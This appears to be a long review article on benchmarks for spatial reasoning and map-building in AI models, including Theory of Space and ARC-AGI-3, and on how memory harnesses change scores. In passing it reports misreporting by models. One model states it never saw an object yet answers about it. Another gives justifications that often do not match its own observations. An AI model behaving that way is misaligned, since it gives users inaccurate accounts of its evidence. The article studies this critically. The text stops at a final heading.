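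*Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?* (Ramakrishnan, Wijmans and colleagues, 2025) introduces SPACE, a benchmark with tasks drawn from decades of research on human and animal cognition. The tasks cover mapping large environments, reasoning about the shapes and layouts of objects, and supporting abilities such as spatial attention and memory. The paper's answer to its title question is "Not yet", because the models were near chance on several classic animal tests. The results cover only models from before spring 2025. The test design remains more useful than the scores because many tasks have both a text version and a picture version. If a model passes in text but fails in pictures, it probably has trouble seeing, and its reasoning may be fine.

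### Correcting for guessing

Suppose a model knows the answer to a fraction k of the questions and guesses the rest, with a chance c of guessing right. Its score is s = k + (1 − k)c. Solving for k gives

k = (s − c) / (1 − c)

A score of 43% on a four-choice test becomes (0.43 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.24. The model has covered only 24% of the distance from chance to a perfect score. The correction changes the picture most for scores that are not far above chance:

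| Test and model | Raw score | Chance | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| MindCube Rotation, GPT-5 | 93.3% | 36.4% | 90% |
| MindCube Among, GPT-5 | 34.2% | 32.3% | 3% |
| PolyComp, GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.0% | 25% | 33% |
| PolyComp, Claude Fable 5 | 39.4% | 25% | 19% |
| PolyComp, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27.5% | 25% | 3% |

*PolyComp* shows that reasoning about 3D blocks was still hard for leading models in August 2026, even though GPT-5.6 Sol wrote an average of more than 42,000 tokens per answer. Gemini's result was statistically indistinguishable from guessing. All three companies have released stronger models since.

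The formula treats a model as either knowing an answer or guessing blindly. A model that can rule out two of four options will get some credit, and one with a consistent misconception can score below zero. If some answers are correct more often than others, c should be the score for always giving the most common answer. People's scores need the same correction before anyone compares them with a model's.

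### What studies of older models can still show

Snorkel AI's *Snorkel Spatial* leaderboard, which tests models on a simple text-only grid world, lists GPT-5.4 at 99%, GPT-5-mini at 45% and Claude Opus 4 at 40%. A study that tested only the last two might have concluded that language models cannot handle grids. Several detailed studies from 2026 tested mostly small or superseded models, so their results cannot establish a ceiling. They can still show which abilities a model can have without having others, and which test designs reveal the difference.

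**MentalMap**, the test in *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (Pan, Liao and colleagues, 2026), uses written descriptions of 100 simulated houses in eight languages. Its questions have six levels, from single facts about an object, through changes of viewpoint, to writing out a graph of what contains what. Pan, Liao and colleagues tested 13 models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and open models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters.

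In English, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 89% on single facts, 26% on viewpoint, 57% on tracking changes and 71% on writing the graph. Harder questions alone don't explain the drop on viewpoint, since the model did better on the levels after it. The graph mostly records which object is in which container, which a model can get right without any sense of left and right. Sidhu and Hockenmaier (2026), in *Grid Spatial Understanding*, found something similar on text grids, where most models grasped the basic concepts but struggled with directions relative to an agent's body.

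Pan and colleagues call the drop universal and say that no sufficiently capable model scored even half as high on viewpoint as on basic facts. Their tables include an exception, Llama 3.1 8B in Korean, which scored 41% on facts and 29% on viewpoint. The tables also give no basic-facts score for GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Flash. The prompt matters too. When they told DeepSeek to reason step by step, its viewpoint score rose from 10% to 43%, while Qwen2.5-7B's fell by 16 points.

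Native speakers scored 0% on viewpoint questions in all eight languages. Each language had only a few participants, who could not take notes, and skipped questions counted as wrong. Pan and colleagues attribute the result to the limits of verbal working memory. That may well explain the human scores, but the models' results need another explanation because a language model can reread the whole description at every step. Because people scored zero, the test cannot show that models lack an ability people have. It does show that recalling a layout and working out how it looks from another position are separate abilities, at least in models of this size.

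If a model builds a map of a maze, the way the maze is written down should have little effect on how well the model solves it. In *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) generated 50 mazes at each size from 5×5 to 9×9 and presented each one both as a list of connected cells and as a grid of characters with "#" for walls. With step-by-step prompting, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 86% of the 5×5 mazes from the list and 34% from the grid. At 7×7, it solved 80% and 16%. Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-Chat showed similar gaps.

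Li and colleagues conclude that the models rely on tricks specific to one notation. That is reasonable, but the gap may come partly from having to convert the grid into coordinates. The list already contains the coordinates that the answer requires, whereas a model reading the grid has to count rows and columns first. GPT-5-mini had no such gap (30% and 32%), and without step-by-step prompting Gemini did better with the grid. The scoring also accepted only an exact match with one reference path, although these mazes can have several valid routes. All four models were fast, cheap or older, so the percentages are weak evidence about the best systems of late 2026. Running the same items in two notations is still a good test for any new model.

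**Following a route and planning one.** *Limits of Spatial Reasoning Using LLMs* (Ithivatana and Bennett, 2026), presented at the spatial information conference COSIT, used a simulated warehouse on a grid. In one kind of task, GPT-5-mini followed movement instructions and then reported its direction from a target object. It was accurate on short and moderately long routes but less accurate on long ones. Its accuracy fell much more sharply when it had to find the shortest route itself. It was more robust with coloured walls as landmarks than with compass directions.

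This fits the theory, since following a route on a flat floor requires only a running sum, while planning requires a search. A model can therefore have a good map and still fail at planning. Ithivatana and Bennett also gave a smaller set of planning problems to ChatGPT-5.2 with extended thinking, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok Expert. These stronger models also had difficulty pushing pallets in a required order, so small model size alone does not explain that weakness.

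**Testing the parts as well as the total.** Rim, Long and colleagues (2026) adapted a block-counting task from a children's intelligence test in *Spatial-IQ*. They rendered stacks of identical boxes or cans and asked for the total, including hidden objects needed to hold up the visible ones. They also asked nine simpler questions about the same stack in separate queries, such as how many columns, layers and visible objects it has.

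People got 82.1% of the totals right. The best model without special training, Qwen3.5-27B, got 17.7%, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro (14.8%), Claude Opus 4.6 (14.1%) and GPT-5.4 (8.3%). These were leading models in early 2026, so this is the strongest evidence of the four about large systems. When given five answer options, every model scored between 19.5% and 20.7%, which is higher than 17.7% but no better than guessing.

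When people got both the visible and the hidden part right, they also got the total right 90.6% of the time. The figure was 88.9% for Qwen but only 48.0% for Gemini, so Gemini's totals often did not follow from its own answers about the parts.

The clearest split between totals and the other questions came from older Qwen2.5-VL models that Rim and colleagues trained on totals alone. These models got about 40% of totals right, up from 3–4%, but never correctly answered how many layers there were or how many visible objects rested on hidden ones. They usually repeated the total instead. Rim and colleagues acknowledge that such training teaches a model to answer every question with a total, so its wrong answers do not reveal what it computes internally. But someone who saw only the scores on totals would have reported a tenfold improvement in spatial reasoning.

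### A checklist for a new spatial score

- **Ability.** Look for separate scores on relations, distances, viewpoint, planning and rotation. An average can rise while the ability you care about stays flat.
- **Guessing.** Apply (s − c)/(1 − c), with c set to the best score a constant answer could get.
- **Blind score.** Find out how the model does without the pictures, and how much a text-only model can learn from the questions.
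- **Training data.** Check whether the model trained on these items, or on others from the same templates or program.
- **People.** Check that they answered the same items under the same conditions, including notes and time. On Spatial-IQ's mental rotation questions people scored only about 46%, so a low model score there means less.
- **Model.** Note the exact version, its size and whether it reasoned before answering. A small model's failure is evidence about that model.
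- **Scoring.** Make sure that every valid answer counts as correct, especially for routes.
- **Sample size.** With 50 items, a score near 50% has a margin of about 14 points either way. The five points between GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 on Snap's test come to four questions.

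## Separating errors of sight from errors in the map

If an agent explores three rooms and reports a lamp in the wrong corner, it may have misread the picture, or read it correctly and then put the lamp in the wrong place on its map. It may also have guessed without looking into that corner. These errors need different fixes, and a score that combines them is weak evidence of a ceiling on how well the model can learn maps.

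*Theory of Space* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, February 2026) separates errors of sight from errors in the map by removing one difficulty at a time. Anyone can repeat the procedure with a newer model.

### The same rooms in words and in pictures

A program generates three connected rooms, each a grid of 6×6 cells, and puts four objects in each room. The agent starts at a random spot. It is given the number of rooms and the names of all 12 objects, but not their locations. At each step it can turn, go to an object it can see, or observe the 90° in front of it. It decides when to stop exploring, up to a limit of 20 steps.

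Every layout comes in a text version and an image version. In the text version, each observation is a phrase such as "chair is front-left and near", where "near" means at most two cells away. In the image version, each observation is a rendered picture. The agent also gets reference pictures that show what one cell of distance looks like and which side of each object is the front. As with the paired tasks in SPACE, a model that does well only in the text version probably has trouble interpreting the images.

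The next comparison removes the need to explore. In what Zhang and colleagues call the passive condition, a scripted explorer goes through the rooms by a fixed routine, looking in all four directions at each stop, and the model only reads the log. The model explores for itself in the active condition. In both conditions, it then answers open-ended questions from nine tasks, such as giving the direction from one object to another, describing the view from an object, or listing every object's coordinates. Each condition has 2,700 questions, three per task for each of 100 layouts.

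Finally, they gave the models the true map and asked the same kinds of question.

| What the model had to work with | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| The true map | about 95% | about 95% |
| Text, scripted explorer's log | 83.9% | 86.7% |
| Text, exploring for itself | 72.0% | 81.5% |
| Images, scripted explorer's log | 57.1% | 60.5% |
| Images, exploring for itself | 46.0% | 57.3% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 29.6% when exploring with images, and the two open models able to do so scored 14% and 21%. People scored 96.4% with images and 86.7% with text. Only three people took part, on five layouts of each kind, so the exact human figures are unreliable. But the gap between 96% and 57% is too large for the small sample to explain, and people scored higher with images than with text, while every model scored lower.

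### Where the points go

The top row of the table shows that both models can work out directions, views and routes almost perfectly when given a correct map, so the questions themselves are not too hard for them. Nearly all of the drop in their scores below 95% comes from building the map.

The other rows break that loss into three parts. GPT-5.2 loses about 11 points when it has to assemble the map from a written log, another 27 when the log consists of pictures, and another 11 when it has to explore for itself. For Gemini 3 Pro the losses are about 8, 26 and 3. Exploring lowers scores by roughly the same amount in text (12 points for GPT-5.2 and 5 for Gemini 3 Pro), which suggests that exploring and seeing can reasonably be treated as separate problems.

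The split is still rough. The text log describes distances and directions in the same categories that the questions use, so the loss of 26 or 27 points includes errors in turning a picture into those categories. The text is also coarse, so some of the first loss may come from missing information. A more thorough scripted explorer, which picks viewpoints that settle the remaining ambiguities, raised GPT-5.2's text score to 90.4% but made no difference to Gemini's.

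The true-map test is also limited, because it shows only that these models can use a map they are given. A list of correct coordinates turns a spatial question into arithmetic, which the models are good at. A model's own belief about the rooms may be in a form that is much harder to use.

### How much the agent has found out

An agent can have a bad map because it looked in the wrong places. To measure this in the text version, Zhang and colleagues calculate how far the agent's observations narrow down the position of each object:

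E = 1 − Σᵢ log₂ max(1, Cᵢ) / (N log₂ M)

N is the number of objects, M is the number of cells where an object could be at the start, and Cᵢ is the number of cells where object i could still be, given everything the agent has observed. The logarithm is the number of halvings needed to narrow the possibilities to one cell. E is 0 when the agent has learned nothing and 1 when only one possible cell is left for every object.

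Three rooms of 36 cells make 108 cells, and log₂ 108 is about 6.75. Suppose the observations narrow every object down to four cells. Since log₂ 4 = 2,

E = 1 − (12 × 2) / (12 × 6.75) ≈ 0.70

Now suppose the agent does equally well in two rooms but never enters the third. The four missing objects must be somewhere in that room's 36 cells, and log₂ 36 is about 5.17, so

E = 1 − (8 × 2 + 4 × 5.17) / (12 × 6.75) ≈ 0.55

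The value also depends on M, so scores are comparable only if they start from the same M. Zhang and colleagues' own program starts from a 20×20 map, or 400 cells, and on that scale four cells per object would give 0.77.

E measures what a perfect reasoner could have concluded from the agent's observations. A standard constraint-solving program works out which cells remain possible given those observations, so E does not depend on the model's beliefs. A low E means the agent explored badly. If E is high and the map is still wrong, the agent had the evidence but failed to combine it correctly.

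GPT-5.2 gained information quickly and then levelled off. It tended to head for every new door as soon as it saw one, leaving the current room half explored, and it often stopped too early. Gemini 3 Pro usually turned all the way round before moving on. With images, the scripted explorer needed about nine steps to cover the rooms, and people took 9.8 on average. Gemini took 13.6 and GPT-5.2 took 17.2, yet their answers were still worse than the ones they gave from the script's log.

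With images, the gap between reading the log and exploring was wider in larger places. It grew from 8 points in two rooms to 12 in four for GPT-5.2, and from less than 1 to 5 for Gemini. Four rooms is only the size of a small flat, so these results are weak evidence about a building as large as a hospital.

### Misread facings and overwritten positions

At each step, Zhang and colleagues also asked the model to write down two maps. The first shows only what is in view, from the agent's own position. The second is a cognitive map of everything the agent has seen so far, in a frame fixed to the starting point. Errors in the first map are mostly errors of sight. If an object is right in the first map and later wrong in the second, the error arose after the model saw the object.

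The clearest error of sight is misjudging which way an object faces. When an object first came into view in a picture, GPT-5.2 got its facing right 34% of the time and Gemini 44%, where guessing among four directions would give 25%. In text, where the observation states the facing, both were at or near 100%. They judged positions in pictures much better, scoring 72 and 69 out of 100. The errors in facing probably explain why both scored only 36.7% at describing the view from an object in the direction it faces.

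The second finding is belief drift, in which models wrote down an object correctly and later replaced the entry with a worse one. Zhang and colleagues checked at every step whether each known object's entry was at least as accurate as before. With images, positions passed this check 56% of the time for GPT-5.2 and 62% for Gemini.

Drift in positions can't be only a problem of sight, because it also appears in the text version, where both models passed 68% of the position checks. Facings were stable in text (97% and 91%) but unstable in images (65% and 62%).

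It is harder to tell how much damage the drift does. The check counts a tiny shift as a failure just like a large one. Even a careful reasoner working from coarse observations would sometimes revise a lucky early guess for the worse. The models also chose words and numbers with some randomness when writing each map, so two maps based on the same evidence could differ.

Zhang and colleagues also point to the drop in score between the models' first sight of objects and their final maps. GPT-5.2's position score fell from 72 to 42, but the final score also penalises objects the agent never found. A map with nine of the twelve objects, all perfectly placed, scores 75. GPT-5.2 left rooms half explored, so some of its 30-point drop is due to poor exploration. Gemini explored more thoroughly and dropped only six points, from 68.5 to 62.5. Drift does occur, but it lowered Gemini's score much less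 than errors of sight did.

With images, the agents rarely lost track of their heading (93% and 99% correct), but they tracked their position less accurately (65% and 74%). In this test an agent moves by going to an object, so an error in its estimate of the object's location also causes an error in its estimate of its own.

### When the furniture moves

After the exploration, Zhang and colleagues moved or turned four objects and sent the agent back in, with its memory of the first visit intact, to find what had changed. With text, GPT-5.2 and Gemini both scored about 98 or 99 out of 100. With images, GPT-5.2 scored 68 at finding the moved objects and 14 at finding the turned ones, while Gemini scored 83 and 24. GPT-5.2 also kept exploring for about six steps after it had seen the last change.

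The models tended to keep the old layout even after looking at the new one, which Zhang and colleagues call belief inertia. For positions, they measure it with

s = cos θ · exp(−d² / 2σ²)

Here θ is the angle between two arrows that start at the object's new true position. One points to where the agent now believes the object is, and the other points to where the agent previously believed it was. The distance d is how far the believed position has moved, and σ is the agent's typical error for objects that did not move. If the errors point in random directions, s averages about zero.

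Suppose a lamp moves from x = 2 to x = 6, and the agent changes its belief from 2 to 3. The remaining error points toward the old position, so cos θ = 1. The belief has moved one cell, so with σ = 1 the score is e^(−1/2), or about 0.61. If the agent had changed its belief to 7, the error would point away from the old position and the score would be practically zero.

With images, average inertia for positions was 0.35 for GPT-5.2 and 0.14 for Gemini. With text, it was 0.13 and 0.06. Both models therefore show some bias toward old positions even when the task doesn't require vision, and GPT-5.2's bias is much stronger with images.

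The figures for facing look more dramatic but are weaker evidence. With images, GPT-5.2 repeated its old answer for 69% of the turned objects and Gemini for 51%, against 5.5% and 8% in text. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models fail to overwrite their memories. But a model that sees every chair as facing north, before and after the change, would score 100% on this measure without remembering anything, and we already know that both models are bad at reading facings from pictures. One way to test this is to show the new picture to a copy of the model that has no memory of the first visit. If the copy makes the same mistake, the mistake comes from sight rather than memory.

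### Does a written map show what the model believes?

All of these diagnoses rely on maps that the model writes on request, and there are reasons to be careful with them.

A language model with the whole history in its context window does not need to store a finished map. It may build one from old observations only when asked. In that case, an "overwritten" entry is an error in a new calculation, not a change in a stored belief. The format also allows only one position per object, so an agent that thinks the lamp is equally likely to be in either of two corners has to pick one or leave the lamp out.

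Zhang and colleagues had the models write out the map before answering the questions. If the models normally answered from the same map, this should have helped or made little difference, but scores fell slightly. The researchers infer that the models' internal belief is better than the map they write. That may be right, but a wrong written map may instead have misled models that would otherwise have gone back to the original observations. In earlier work on VSI-Bench and MindCube, laying out a map first improved the answers, so the effect seems to depend on the task and the quality of the map.

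The written maps contain information about the answers. Across layouts, the correlation between the accuracy of a model's map and its score on the questions was 0.57 for GPT-5.2 and 0.65 for Gemini with images, and 0.42 and 0.47 in text. Map accuracy and question scores therefore share about a third to two fifths of their variation with images, and about a fifth in text. Some of this overlap may arise only because an agent that skips a room gets both the map and the answers wrong.

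A written map can therefore show which kinds of error are common, but a wrong entry does not prove that the model lacks better information. Probes, which read positions from a network's internal activity, avoid the writing step but have their own difficulties.

### How reliable is sight on its own?

Because errors of sight account for the largest share of the loss, it helps to test sight without any map. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) did this for 18 models in November 2026, as part of a wider test of very easy tasks. One of its 544 questions is how many mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them.

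*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When they had to answer correctly across repeated tries and close variants of the same question, the average fell to 86%, and GPT-6.2 Astra led with 92.4%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less with perception than with text.

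Kelly and colleagues deliberately built their test from questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong, so the error rates are higher than on ordinary pictures. They also used single questions, with no tools or exploration. Still, consistency matters a great deal for maps. If an agent reads each of 12 objects correctly 97% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets all 12 right only about 69% of the time.

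Other tests from autumn 2026 also attribute most failures to perception. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorts 8,573 failed first attempts at intuitive visual questions by cause. It attributes 53% to perception, 41% to inferring something that the picture only implies, and 5% to abstract reasoning. When five or more models failed the same task, most of them usually failed for the same reason, so asking a second model is a weak safeguard. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), all eight original models failed 16% of the 2,876 items in all three runs. GPT-6-Astra, added later, ranked first outright in 11 of the 21 abilities.

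An older experiment shows why every test of maps needs a one-picture control. In *REM*, Thompson, Garcia-Lopez and Bisk (2025) moved a camera through simple scenes of coloured cones, spheres and blocks, and described every movement to the model. On a sample of 154 questions, OpenAI's o3 scored 80% and people scored 98%. The model was especially bad at counting objects, and it undercounted even when given a single picture, with nothing to remember from earlier ones. It reported about 65% of the objects in a single picture and about 73% over several pictures. Without the single-picture test, the undercounting could have been mistaken for a failure to keep track of objects between pictures.

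### Models of late 2026

Nobody seems to have published a rerun of Theory of Space with the newest models, but two later studies used similar methods and found different results.

*Seeking in Space* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models in November 2026 on photographs from 72 real indoor scenes. Each model started from one view, could take up to 40 steps, and then answered several questions about distances and directions. Liu and colleagues compared each model's score with its score when they showed it the shortest route that included all the necessary evidence.

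On the ideal route, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 85.6% and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 89.7%. Expert annotators scored 82.5% from the same kind of views, though the models had a slight advantage because only they received the exact camera positions. Both models still scored much higher than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which got 57% and 60% from a scripted explorer's pictures.

These questions don't test whether a model can judge the orientation of objects, which earlier models were worst at. Liu and colleagues calculated all the answers from the centres of the objects and the agent's starting pose, so a model never has to tell which way a chair faces. The results show that the best models can now see where things are and combine several views, but not that they have overcome the problem with orientation.

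When the models had to explore for themselves, Opus dropped to 74.0% and Sol to 68.7%. Opus stopped early, while Sol used all its steps but spent about a third of its moves returning to views it had already seen. Both still found all the evidence more often than a random walk of the same length. They lost part of that advantage because the harness kept only the first picture and the eight most recent.

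That loss differed a lot between models. On questions whose evidence had left the context window, Opus scored almost as well as before (0.83 against 0.87), while GPT-6.1 Terra fell from 0.78 to 0.26. Terra declined to answer 71% of those questions rather than make up positions. When Liu and colleagues asked it for a map, it could place only 15% of the objects that had dropped out of the window, against 91% of those still in it. In this case at least, the written map and the answers agree. By contrast, in 37% of its episodes Opus wrote that it had never seen some object and then answered the question about it anyway, which the scoring rewards.

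Training on spatial questions did not help here. SenseNova-SI, the model series that scored 85.7% on MindCube, scored 32% to 35% on the ideal route, about the same as without pictures.

The other study, *Explore, Map, Remember, Decide* (La Malfa, Alon and colleagues, 2026), builds directly on Theory of Space. Eleven models explored 16 simulated buildings with four to six rooms, in 5,552 episodes. Each model had to search the building during an evacuation alarm and name the safest room for people to gather in. In one condition a program kept the map, and in the other the model had to remember everything from its own history. Because the simulator records what was in view, La Malfa and colleagues can distinguish objects the agent never saw, objects it saw but never wrote down, and objects it wrote down and later forgot.

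The eight open models entered about half of the rooms and saw 39% of the objects when a program kept the map. Without that help, the share of seen objects that appeared in their final maps fell from 56% to 29%. Objects they had never written down correctly accounted for 15 of those 27 points, and objects they had forgotten accounted for the other 12.

Gemini 4 Argon did far better than the others. Working from its own history, it entered every room, saw 81% of the objects, had 88% of those in its final map and kept 97% of what it had ever written down correctly. GPT-6 Sol had 59% of the objects it saw in its final map, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had 43%. To save money, La Malfa and colleagues switched off reasoning for those two and set it to low for Gemini, so the study probably understates what all three can do. Retention this high over a whole building, even with little reasoning, is hard to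 reconcile with the idea that drift is inherent to language models.

La Malfa and colleagues then made conditions worse in ways that separate the kinds of error. Near-darkness hardly changed where the agents went, and the share of objects they saw fell by only 7 to 12 points. But the share of those objects that made it into the map fell by about 30 points. Since a program was keeping the map, this was a failure of sight. Thick smoke mainly reduced the number of objects that came into clear view. Motion noise made the agent's reported position drift without changing the pictures, and the closed models' maps became less accurate, with Gemini's position errors growing by 60%.

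Gemini 4 Argon had the best maps, but only 60% of the checkable claims it made to justify its choice matched what it had observed, the lowest share of any model. Some of the other models relied more on room names than on what they had seen. When La Malfa and colleagues swapped the names of two rooms and changed nothing else, the closed models followed the name to the other room in 22% of runs, compared with 5% when they got the same prompt again. Gemini was the only one of the eleven models that did not show this effect.

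### Finding the right picture and keeping count

A model can answer many questions about a place without a map. To say what colour the library door is, it only has to find one picture of the door. But to say how many different bicycles the agent passed all day, it has to recognise the ones it has already counted and keep a running total. Jacob Thompson's Carnegie Mellon thesis, *Evaluating World Models in Embodied Question Answering* (2026), calls the first kind of question selection and the second propagation, and finds that the best-known tests for embodied agents mostly require selection.

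Thompson therefore built Campus-Bench, which has three recordings of a university campus, each several hours long, and both kinds of question about each recording. A leading model with a long context window did well on selection but very badly on propagation. When the same model built an explicit memory of places and objects as it went, it did much better on propagation and remained competitive on selection.

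Thompson concludes that the models struggle to maintain state internally. Poor sight alone would not explain why selection went so well, since both kinds of question use the same pictures. But with explicit memory, the model also goes through the pictures bit by bit instead of processing hours of them at once, so it may detect more in them. To rule this out, one could have the model go through the recording in the same small pieces but write only plain descriptions, with no running count or map, and then ask it the same questions.

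## Separating the model's limits from those of its memory settings

Thompson's campus result does not show whether explicit memory helped the model remember more or look more closely. The ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games allow a cleaner comparison because the agent receives each scene as a grid of text symbols, so visual perception matters much less. In 2026, testers ran the same models on the same games and changed only how the software handled their memory. Scores rose by 25 to 80 percentage points.

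### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that the AI researcher François Chollet founded with Mike Knoop, released the test in March 2026. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 small games. In each one, the player sees a 64×64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours and can use up to five keys, an undo button and a click on any cell. Nothing moves until the player acts. The games have no instructions or stated goal, so the player has to work out from the effects of its actions what the objects are, what the controls do and what counts as winning.

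Each game has several levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later ones combine rules the player should have learned by then. An agent therefore has to build a world model, in the sense of P(s′ | s, a), during play and carry it from level to level. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols, and checked that random play would solve a level less than once in 10,000 attempts.

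Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only games that at least two of them finished. So "Humans can solve 100% of the environments" means that somebody finished each game, but a typical person may not finish all of them. The median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes.

### How the score works

ARC Prize scores a level by comparing the agent's number of actions, a, with a human baseline, h:

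S = min(1.15, h/a)²

The baseline is roughly the median number of actions taken by people who completed that level on their first try. If the baseline is 20 actions and the agent takes 40, the agent scores (20/40)², or 25%. The cap of 1.15 stops one lucky exploit from dominating the result. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking does not lower the score.

Later levels count more toward the score: with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which add up to 15. An agent that clears the first two levels in as many actions as a human and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2)/15, or 20%. If it needs twice as many actions as a human on both, it scores 5%. ARC Prize also stops a model that has used five times the human number of actions on a level.

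These rules make low scores look even lower. In spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18% on the 55 semi-private games, which ARC Prize uses to test commercial models. With five levels per game, an agent would score about 0.43% by clearing only the introductory level of three or four games at the human pace. That is a very poor result, but the percentage doesn't measure how much the model understood compared with a person.

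A score of 100% is also well above the human average. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from ARC Prize's logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

### Three failures in 160 replays

To find out why the scores were so low, ARC Prize reviewed 160 replays and reasoning traces from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. It wrote a solution for each public game, had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with the solution, and checked the findings by hand. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports three common failures.

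In the most common failure, a model identified what an action did but never turned this into a rule it could use. In the game cd82, the player must rotate a container and then dip it in paint to copy a target pattern. Opus had identified the action that rotated the container by step 4, and had observed another action pour the paint by step 6. It never combined the two into a plan, and it scored zero.

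The models also mistook new games for old ones. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, a game about combining keys, as a version of Breakout, and wasted its actions testing ideas that make sense only in Breakout. Across the replays, the models brought up Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban, Pong and several others.

The third failure was winning a level for the wrong reason. Opus cleared the first level of ka59 in 37 actions while falsely believing that a click teleported the active character, a mistake that didn't prevent it from winning. The second level required the player to match shapes and push them, but Opus kept clicking on targets to "fill" them and never recovered.

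Opus tended to fail by confidently settling on a wrong theory, while GPT-5.5 often mentioned the right idea among many others without committing to it. In the game ar25, GPT-5.5 identified the mirrored movements but kept returning to Pong and the Tower of Hanoi.

This behavior could reflect how language models think, but we should also expect an agent to keep restarting its theory if the software erases its reasoning after every move. The evidence about GPT-5.5 has a further weakness, because the model didn't return its reasoning in the scored runs and ARC Prize had to use a separate mode that prompted it to explain itself. The ka59 failure is harder to attribute to forgetting, since Opus kept its mistaken theory.

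### Changing only the memory

OpenAI's Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders investigated the low scores in July 2026. The company's newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had solved open problems in mathematics but scored only 7.8% on the semi-private games. They found two causes in the official harness.

The harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after each action. The model could still see its past moves and the brief notes it had written next to them, but not the plans and conclusions behind those moves, so it had to work out the game again on every turn.

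It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. A 64×64 grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the history could hold only about 42 grids. A person needs about 50 actions to finish the sixth level of one public game, vc33. An agent that took as many actions would lose the record of the start of that level before finishing it, along with the record of all earlier levels.

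Bigio and Sanders ran the 25 public games again with two settings that OpenAI already used in ChatGPT and in its coding agent, Codex. One kept the model's private reasoning between actions. The other replaced truncation with compaction, so the model continued from a summary of the history. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many output tokens because it no longer had to reinterpret the game on every move. The model solved all six levels of one game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

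Both runs used the same weights and games, so at least 25 of the missing points were not due to limits on what the model could learn. OpenAI has an interest in this conclusion, but anyone can repeat the comparison on the public games. The comparison's main weakness is that both settings were changed together, so the published scores can't show how much each contributed. A third run, with retained reasoning and the old truncation, would have separated their effects.

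Even with good memory, GPT-5.6 Sol scored about ten points below the average tester and more than 60 points below a perfect score, so some of the failures in the replays may well have come from limits of the models.

### GPT-6 Astra on two harnesses

In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, with two harnesses. The Standard harness is a minimal interface that works the same way for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features designed by the model's developer, which for Astra were again retained reasoning and compaction.

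ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the semi-private results for every level of reasoning effort, which is the setting for how much private reasoning the model does before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
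| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The Provider Adapter runs also cost less at every level of reasoning effort, roughly $17,000 to $23,000 each compared with $26,000 to $50,000 on the Standard harness. Reasoning effort hardly matters with the adapter but matters a great deal on the Standard harness, perhaps because a model that loses its earlier reasoning has to redo it each time. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scores 34 points higher with reasoning switched off in the adapter than at maximum effort on the Standard harness.

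The bottom row is the most informative. If "none" means no private reasoning, the adapter had nothing to retain, and the gap of about 61 points must come from how the two harnesses handle the rest of the history. The odd order of the last two Standard scores also fits this explanation. A model without private reasoning may do its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness can carry forward, while a model on low effort thinks briefly in private and loses the result. This is a guess, and ARC Prize publishes a single run per setting, so small differences in the table mean little, though it would take a lot of noise to produce a 61-point gap.

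The model itself had also improved. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score", and many reports compared this with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW made the same comparison in its launch coverage but later noted that the two scores come from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large gain. Better memory settings added another 36 or 37 points.

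We don't know how much of the increase came from training on similar games. The launch paper warned that developers could generate lookalike games in bulk and train on them, and said something similar appeared to have happened with the two earlier ARC tests. Such training would weaken the comparison between Sol and Astra, but not the one between Astra's two harnesses, which run the same weights.

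### An expectation that failed

Before the launch, ARC Prize expected the number of actions to keep distinguishing AI systems from people. Even when an AI system solved a game, it would probably need much more exploration than a person. This expectation was reasonable, because the best entries in a 2025 preview contest had mostly searched through possible actions for a winning combination.

Astra's results refuted it. With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and on average 51.7% fewer per level. ARC Prize now describes a nearly binary pattern in which, once a frontier model understands a game's rules, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do.

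This bears on the argument that language models need far more experience than humans. Astra was trained on vastly more data than any person sees, but it learned the rules of a new game from fewer interactions than most successful players needed. That is the kind of learning within the context window that Amodei expects to be enough, at least for small games. The run that scored 98.6% cost about $315 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game they attempted. The testers also had no scratch pad, whereas the model could draw on a written record.

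### The shorthand Astra invented

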